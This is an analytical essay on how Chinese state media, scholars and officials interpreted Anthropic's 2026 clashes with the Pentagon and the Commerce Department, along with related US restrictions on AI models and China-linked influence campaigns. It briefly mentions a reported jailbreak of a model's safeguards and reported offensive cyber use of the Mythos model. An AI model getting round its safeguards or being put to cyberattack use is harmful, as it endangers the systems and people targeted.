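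The survey's main theme was state power over companies. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that for Washington, national security was "a political tool aimed at making enterprises serve its own interests", and argued that a government loses moral authority when it defines national security arbitrarily. American officials have long made a similar complaint about Chinese companies, which can be legally required to help the intelligence services. Anthropic gave this requirement as a reason for its own ban on Chinese-owned customers.

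Several commentators in the survey thought Anthropic's own success had hurt it. They argued that officials who accept that a company's technology is vital to national security will then conclude that no private company should set the terms on which the military uses it. The commentators could cite Amodei, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

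The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, made the same argument. Its paper *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) held that Anthropic had helped build the case for controlling powerful AI as a weapon, and that Washington was now applying that logic to the company.

The argument explains why the Pentagon cared so much about one supplier, but it doesn't explain the quarrel very well. OpenAI had also called its data centres a strategic capability for national security, and it gained a classified agreement just as Anthropic lost one. Anthropic got into trouble because it refused a contract term. A military that already relied on Claude in its operations would probably have resented that refusal even if Amodei had never mentioned China.

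In February Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, dropping a commitment to pause training whenever a model reached certain danger thresholds. Some commentators in the survey took this as further proof that state priorities always override company ethics. But the Pentagon's ultimatum was about how it could use Claude, not about pauses in training, and Anthropic kept the two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed. Competition from other labs could explain the change just as well.

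### Commentators who saw a real conflict

Other Chinese writers paid more attention to Anthropic's resistance itself. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, the American newsletter ChinaTalk's collection of translated commentary, quotes the business site TMTPost as announcing "open, no-holds-barred confrontation" between Washington and Silicon Valley. The news outlet The Paper noted that more than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Several American technology trade associations later filed a court brief supporting the company as well.

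TMTPost expected Anthropic to lose and predicted that the "wheels of power" would crush idealists who tried to balance commerce and ethics. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers thought the United States was belatedly learning that commercial AI companies can't set their own limits on military use, a point China had settled years earlier. People who take this for granted at home would expect Washington to prevail, so their expectation isn't independent evidence that it will.

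The business site 36Kr suspected Anthropic of lobbying. It described the accusation of copying that Anthropic published on 23 February as an attempt to win a contract dispute by invoking the China threat. The timing is consistent with this, since the ultimatum in the dispute came the same week, but any such attempt failed within days.

Xinzhi Observatory, a column on Guancha, offered a more generous explanation. It argued that Amodei considers very capable AI dangerous in anyone's hands, and that this belief explains both his hostility to Chinese labs and his refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The column accepted that Anthropic had contributed to American talk of competition with China, but said the company drew "red lines in both directions". 36Kr's explanation covers only why Anthropic wanted Washington's help against its Chinese competitors, while the column's also covers why the company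 would choose that week to defy the Pentagon.

Scholars who spoke to China Daily in March focused more on the effect on other companies. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University warned that punishing firms for keeping safety limits teaches the industry to put contracts first (Yang, 2026, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*). Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expected companies to have to choose between meeting national security demands and facing sanctions. On this view, one public punishment makes other companies more careful, so the government does not need to command each of them.

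Wang Jiahao, a program officer at the Shanghai Institute of American Studies, saw the dispute as an example of "technological hegemony" that "binds private innovation to state power". A week later, Alvarez (2026) warned in *The fight to control AI*, also published by Beijing Review, that Washington might force AI companies to become "extensions of state power". Both presented Anthropic as resisting the state, but other Chinese commentary portrays it as willingly serving American containment.

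The most authoritative comment came from China's Ministry of National Defense. Alvarez reports that a spokesperson, responding to reports that the US military wanted unrestricted use of AI, warned that letting algorithms decide life and death risked "technological runaway". The spokesperson directed the remark at the US military and, in Alvarez's account, took no position on whether American companies can refuse its orders.

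### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

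Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reason. It described the concern as a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", a limited way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other companies' models already offered the capability in question.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 government-approved companies received the model on 26 June. OpenAI made clear it would have preferred an ordinary release. Commerce Department experts tested the model, and the administration had lifted the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

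In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, published in China Daily the day GPT-5.6 came out, Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2026) likened the Anthropic order to Cold War tactics and called the use of export controls on AI "both naive and futile". Their account of the events matches Bloomberg's. They blamed Washington and described Anthropic as forced into a drastic step, which is close to the instrument reading.

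"Futile" is harder to defend, because the order worked in the short run by cutting off every foreign user. It may still have been pointless if, as Anthropic claimed, other models could do the same things.

Hu Dingkun (2026) gave Chinese-language readers a harsher version in *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' in global AI?"), a signed column in Science and Technology Daily. Hu was responding to an American congressman who had cast the United States as AI's superhero and China as its supervillain. Hu argued that Washington used "security" as a pretext in both June cases and that its real policy was "America First". In Hu's view, the United States would create a technological gap by keeping the best models from other countries, and would keep priority access to them for itself.

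Hu describes the two restrictions accurately and notes that the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models lasted only "for a time" (一度). Hu's explanation fits that ban reasonably well, because the order singled people out by nationality, including citizens of allied countries. But the limits on GPT-5.6 also shut out almost every American customer, and the administration was lifting them as Hu's column appeared, so the explanation fits them poorly. A government that wanted to hoard the model for Americans is unlikely to have cleared it for general release after two weeks. A simpler explanation is that officials were conducting a short safety review, as they claimed to be.

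Hu also treats the companies as Washington's accomplices. Hu complains that OpenAI and Anthropic bar Chinese users, and cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use Mythos for cyberattacks. The column doesn't mention the Pentagon dispute or that Anthropic had refused the military anything. But if the Financial Times was right, at least one American security agency still wanted Anthropic's models three months after the blacklisting, so the break between the company and the government may not have been complete.

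Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University published the fullest scholarly account three days after the order. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), from the university's AI governance centre (CGAIG), starts by discussing an essay Amodei published on 11 June. In it he asked for compulsory testing of powerful models, tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies. Yao and Guo see commercial motives in these proposals, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and could afford tests that would burden smaller competitors. They also see an attempt to repair relations with Trump, citing Amodei's proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States.

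The Commerce Department's order came a day later. Yao and Guo conclude that siding with the government does not exempt a company from government rules, and that the state may turn its power against a company that relies too heavily on that power.

The order could not show that Amodei's approach had failed, since officials had presumably been preparing their letter before he published his essay. But Anthropic had long supported export controls, and that had not protected it either. Yao and Guo could also have made more of Amodei's proposal, which they summarize, that the government should have the authority to block models that posed unacceptable risks. The day after he published the essay, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models without the system of independent testing he had proposed alongside that authority.

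Their evidence about weapons is weaker because Amodei was proposing a law, not changing Anthropic's contract terms, and the company kept fighting the Pentagon in court over those terms.

### What the next promise is worth

A Chinese official could conclude from these events that American labs are independent, because one of them defied the Pentagon. Anthropic's commitments would then deserve to be taken seriously. It told the court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and companies seldom accept losses that large for show. But Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and its campaign for chip controls would also reflect its own convictions, which would be less welcome to Beijing because a friendlier White House could not simply tell the company to drop them.

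An official who concluded that the labs are subordinate to Washington would give their promises much less weight and seek assurances from the US government. The social media account Yuyuantantian took a similar position in August, when it looked to Washington, not Anthropic, for proof that American labs were bound by safety rules.

Neither lesson holds for every kind of promise. A letter from Washington was enough to stop Anthropic from supplying two models, and the company's foreign customers lost access overnight, whatever their contracts said. But by November, months of pressure had not made Anthropic supply something it wanted to withhold. An official therefore has little reason to trust an American lab's promise of continued service, but more reason to trust its promise not to do something.

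Even a promise that a company keeps may change little, because the government can turn to another supplier. City News Service noted in a commentary that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in surveillance data, after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir took over, and the military later used Maven in several conflicts. OpenAI's classified agreement had a similar effect in 2026. So although Anthropic's two limits are good evidence of how the company will behave, they are poor evidence of how the US military will.

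The same caution applies to Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. Slowing down is a form of withholding, so Anthropic could probably keep its word if it chose to, but its competitors might not follow. Global Times' Chinese commentary linked the essay to Washington's pursuit of hegemony and made neither point. At the time, Washington was in court defending its decision to blacklist Anthropic.

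## What public commentary reveals about what Chinese officials believe

Global Times's Chinese commentary attributed Amodei's September essay mainly to American hegemony, while its English report attributed it mainly to Anthropic's business interests. Officials in Beijing may believe either explanation, both or neither. A state newspaper's editors may call an announcement containment because they think it is. They may also expect patriotic readers to like the charge, or hope it will turn foreign governments against American AI. A text's authority level shows who is committed to the charge, but officials can commit themselves to a position they privately doubt.

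Official messages also change faster than beliefs probably do. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, People's Daily described AI safety risks as a challenge shared by China and the United States, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. By late July the commerce ministry was accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism". Officials may have changed their minds in those ten weeks, but the new message could also be explained by the end of the summit and the US Treasury's threat of sanctions.

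### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese officials believe an American company's announcement is part of a plan to contain China. A state newspaper then makes that accusation. The analyst estimates that the paper would print it 90% of the time if officials believed it and 80% of the time if they did not, since the accusation is useful either way.

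In a hypothetical set of 200 such announcements, officials believe the charge in 100 cases. The paper prints it in 90 of those cases and in 80 of the 100 where they don't believe it. Officials therefore believe the charge in 90 of the 170 cases where it appears in print, or about 53%, so the article barely changes the analyst's initial estimate of 50%.

Suppose the government does something it would do 60% of the time if officials believed the charge and only 20% of the time if they did not. By the same arithmetic, they believe it in 60 of the 80 cases where the government acts, and the estimate rises to 75%. Actions are often better evidence because they require some sacrifice, which people are less likely to make if they lack the belief. An action that requires little sacrifice, or one the government would have taken anyway, is no better evidence than an editorial.

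Ten newspaper articles would raise the estimate to about 76% if each editor had decided independently. But Chinese editors often share copy or follow the same instructions, so ten articles may provide little more evidence than one.

With these numbers, an analyst would learn much more from a paper that left out the charge. That happens in 10 of the cases where officials believe it and 20 of the cases where they do not, so the estimate falls to 33%. Chinese state media do sometimes leave it out. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) relayed the company's announcement without accusing anyone of containment. But short news dispatches like this one seldom contain accusations, so the 90% and 80% would not apply. A long commentary that left out the charge where it would obviously fit would be more informative.

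### Specialist writing and unofficial talks

Authors who write for specialists have less reason to use slogans, and their readers are more likely to catch mistakes. Li and Yang's 2025 paper on Stargate came out of a science-planning project, yet it described the companies' venture as having government contracts and state audits. Researchers advising planners had little reason to invent such details as propaganda, so Li and Yang probably believed them.

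Some writing for specialists is closer to diplomacy. In June 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The centre had held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Much as a ministry would, the report's introduction praises the "constructive exchanges" between the Chinese and American presidents and calls for cooperation.

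Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, has taken a fairly consistent position in public. Xiao criticised the idea of an AI race in May and argued for practical cooperation alongside competition in September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). This consistency is modest evidence that Xiao is sincere, but weaker evidence of what officials believe, because they may value a scholar for saying agreeable things to Americans.

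The Brookings talks are a "Track II" dialogue, in which scholars and former officials meet without formally representing their governments. Participants can speak more frankly there, but the public hears little of what they say. When the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner held a similar dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, they kept the discussions off the record and published a text that both delegations had agreed on. Participants' accounts usually describe the mood more than the arguments. An American who took part in the Brookings talks said in *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that "mutual anxiety" about AI's effect on national security seemed to unite the two countries.

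At a closed meeting hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, the company's model for finding software weaknesses, and they refused. The New York Times reported the exchange in May, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Someone who thought Washington made all of Anthropic's decisions would have had little reason to ask the company, so the request is some evidence against the instrument reading. However, the request was easy to make, and the representative may have been trying to find out who decided.

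The choice of negotiators is also an action, but its meaning is ambiguous. When the two governments last held official AI talks, in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the agencies that regulate AI played supporting roles. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, infers that Beijing saw the talks as part of a broader effort and not mainly as technical negotiations. That seems plausible, but the foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy and would probably have led the delegation whatever its officials thought of American companies.

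### Whether the Bank of China was answering Stargate

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a plan to provide at least 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over five years to organisations across the AI industry. If Beijing had ordered the plan in response to Stargate, that would be good evidence that Chinese leaders took the American project seriously and perhaps saw it as a national programme.

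Some Western technology sites reported it that way. TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) called the plan an "entirely state-sponsored initiative" to rival Stargate, citing a post on X. Wccftech wrote that China had pledged the money, although the statement it translated mentioned only the bank.

The dates make it unlikely that the Bank of China's plan was a reply to Stargate. Trump announced Stargate on 21 January and TechPowerUp published its article on the 26th, so the bank would have had less than a week to devise a five-year plan for a whole industry. The bank's annual report lists the plan among its work on technology finance in 2024, though the bank wrote the report after the year had ended and could have included something it finished in January. But the bank's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance* also describes the plan as part of a wider lending programme,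 next to a special loan for computing power.

In May 2026 the Bank of China made a similar pledge to another industry, promising at least 1 trillion yuan for biomedicine over five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). One trillion yuan seems to be the bank's standard pledge to industries that the government favours.

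Stargate may still have influenced the date of the announcement or the attention it received. López reports in *China is Keeping a Close Eye on the Stargate Project* that analysts at the time also expected China to spend more on AI because of American competition. López describes China's response as "already underway" and cites at least 250 advanced data centres that China had finished or was building by June 2024. These show that China was investing heavily in computing, but it began them months before Trump announced Stargate, so they cannot have been a response to his announcement.

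The bank would probably have published its AI plan whether or not officials thought Stargate was a government programme. In the terms of the worked example, the two percentages are nearly equal, so the plan should hardly change anyone's estimate of what those officials believed.

### The penalty that Beijing considered

State media sounded confident in July 2026, saying that Washington wanted official talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). But on 4 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were privately anxious about Anthropic's Mythos model, which they thought the United States could use as an offensive weapon. *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, adds that the officials questioned why Anthropic denied China access even for normal purposes.

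If Bloomberg's sources were right, officials were more worried than their newspapers suggested. Both accounts could be true, since a government can expect to do well in AI generally and still fear one model that is very good at breaking into computers. The complaint about access also suggests that officials thought access was partly Anthropic's decision.

The sources said that Beijing had no immediate plan to act against Anthropic, but that officials were preparing countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies first. The options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out that Anthropic doesn't operate in China, so a penalty would be "a signal, not a blow".

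Private remarks can also be meant to send a message. Xi was due to visit the United States seven weeks later, and the unnamed people who told Bloomberg about a list of countermeasures may have wanted Washington to read about it and be deterred. The officials' fear of Mythos is more credible than their readiness to punish Anthropic, because admitting the fear made China look weaker.

In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, and the administration ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected to both on 20 October. The ministry promised "all necessary measures", a phrase it had already used in July, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of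 ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) notes that the ministry did not specify any. A search found no sign that Beijing had penalised Anthropic by early December.

Beijing has carried out such threats in other fields. In June it barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American defence, aerospace and rare-earth companies after Washington expanded a blacklist of Chinese firms, as Ormiston (2026) reported for Euronews. In August it imposed sanctions over an American ban on Chinese drones and an import ban aimed at forced labour, while insisting it was acting with restraint, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company that needs Chinese materials is a more useful target to Beijing than one that has already refused to do business with China.

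Beijing's inaction is therefore only weak evidence that its officials see Anthropic as independent of Washington. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that they would penalise the company 10% of the time if they thought it served a containment plan and 5% of the time if they did not. If we initially put the chance that they think so at 50%, seeing no penalty would lower it only to 49%.

Even a penalty would have been hard to interpret. Punishing American AI companies for something their government did, as was reportedly planned, would have fit the fusion reading, but it wouldn't have shown that Beijing held the companies responsible. Beijing punished the ten companies in June over the Pentagon's blacklist, and that doesn't imply that it thought they had written the list. A penalty in response to Anthropic's own ban on Chinese customers would have been better evidence, because Beijing would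 have been punishing the company for its own decision.

### The accounts that OpenAI banned

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users had tried to influence American debates about AI and technology policy without revealing who they were. People running a covert campaign don't have to worry about committing a ministry to a position. These users also gave ChatGPT instructions, which show their intentions more directly than the finished posts do.

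The first group produced English comments and cartoons saying that data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI thought this group's users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. The second group criticised American tariffs and accused the United States of seeking technological dominance and the power to write the rules. Its users told ChatGPT to draw Trump and leave out Xi Jinping.

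OpenAI's evidence came mostly from its own records. Both groups wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their locations with virtual private networks. Users in the first group asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about building believable accounts and avoiding detection, while users in the second used the vocabulary of China's public security system. One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army" (水军), a Chinese term for people who flood a website with coordinated comments. OpenAI then matched the text and pictures to posts on X.

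OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts it banned. It placed the second group's activity in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations, meaning that the posts stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation. The first group's posts appeared on several platforms, but OpenAI found that neither campaign attracted much genuine response. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) both made the limited response clear. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) suggests a much larger effect than the company found.

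OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject because it was building data centres that some Americans opposed. Its report could make those opponents look like dupes of Beijing, and Bloomberg noted that others in the technology industry had recently made similar claims. OpenAI did call the debate legitimate and acknowledge that the accounts had exploited concerns people already had. Outsiders can see the posts in its screenshots but can't check the prompts, which contain the best evidence of who the users were.

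The attribution is weaker for a related group of accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts. It linked the accounts to the second group because they repeatedly amplified that group's posts, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours. X appears to have decided on its own to suspend the accounts that quoted that post, which supports the view that they were fake but does not show who ran them.

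If OpenAI is right about the first group, the users were contractors writing what a client wanted. They posed as Americans worried about their bills, so the posts are not evidence of what they themselves thought. The second group's charge that Washington wants to write the rules for technology is close to what Tian Feng told Global Times about Stargate, and someone was evidently producing posts making that charge in bulk, to order. The campaigns suggest that some Chinese authorities thought American data centres were worth opposing. But the provincial governments that OpenAI mentions are well below the leaders who decide policy towards the United States, and OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, the second group belonged to.

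### Jervis on seeing rivals as more united than they are

If Chinese officials sincerely believe, as many commentators write, that American companies and the US government are carrying out one plan, they could be making a common mistake. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), and again in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is.

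Jervis explained the tendency by saying that people want to fit complicated and unrelated events into a coherent pattern. Officials also know about the quarrels and blunders in their own government, but mostly see only what other governments end up doing. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide that summarises the book, lists a related error, in which governments exaggerate their own importance in other countries' decisions. Someone in Beijing who makes both errors will see a plan behind American actions and assume that it is about China.

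If Jervis is right about this case, Chinese writers are likely to treat actions that different Americans take around the same time as steps in one campaign. They are also likely to overlook or explain away open disagreements among Americans, and to interpret decisions Americans made for domestic reasons as China policy. Propagandists would write in much the same way for the public, so the claim also needs support from texts written for insiders, which should contain the same errors if it is correct.

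Li and Yang's planning paper described Stargate as far more centralised than it was. But Li Zheng, who works for the Ministry of State Security's think tank, described companies struggling with their own government's tariffs. The Fudan University researchers who wrote about the May summit fall somewhere in between. They mentioned Anthropic's appeal for tighter controls directly after a House bill to align allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment, as if the two belonged together, but they concluded that Washington was compromising.

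Yuyuantantian, the CCTV-affiliated account that attacked Anthropic in August, expressed both views in one post. It called American proposals for controlling AI part of an effort to contain China. According to Bloomberg, which says the account often signals official thinking, it also complained that the US government had "repeatedly retreated" from guarding safety boundaries and that American companies had partly defined the order China was being asked to accept. Jervis's claim would lead one to expect the post to portray a tightly coordinated rival, but it describes a government that gives way to its companies.

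Later writers have found this tendency on both sides. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), Lieberthal, a leading American specialist on China, and Wang, a leading Chinese specialist on America, each described his own government's view of the other. They concluded that neither side understood the other's policymaking well, including how its government deals with other organisations, and that each therefore saw more planning and coordination in the other's actions than there was. In *The Understanding Gap* (2021), Wang wrote that distrust had deepened.

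Americans provided new examples in 2026. US officials told The New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the think tank's request for Mythos in Singapore. They may have had intelligence to support this, but the published account cites none. OpenAI found it notable that the false claims about its users' data followed a party meeting that made AI a strategic priority, but could not identify who was responsible. Both inferences could be correct, and such inferences are more plausible about China than about the United States because the party has more control over companies and think tanks. Even so, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that brings together technical testing, security, industrial policy and diplomacy on AI.

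These examples illustrate Jervis's claim about centralisation but do not test it, because nobody selected them at random or counted examples of the opposite mistake. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) warned that misperceptions vary too much for anyone to draw definite conclusions about their effect on war. No study appears to have tested whether the claim holds for Chinese opinions of American AI companies.

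A researcher could do so by collecting predictions that Chinese writers made before it was clear whether a company and the US government agreed, for example before Washington dropped the chip rule that Anthropic wanted to strengthen. The researcher would also have to count writers who underestimated the coordination, as Liang and Hu perhaps did in May 2026 when they blamed Anthropic and left out the White House.
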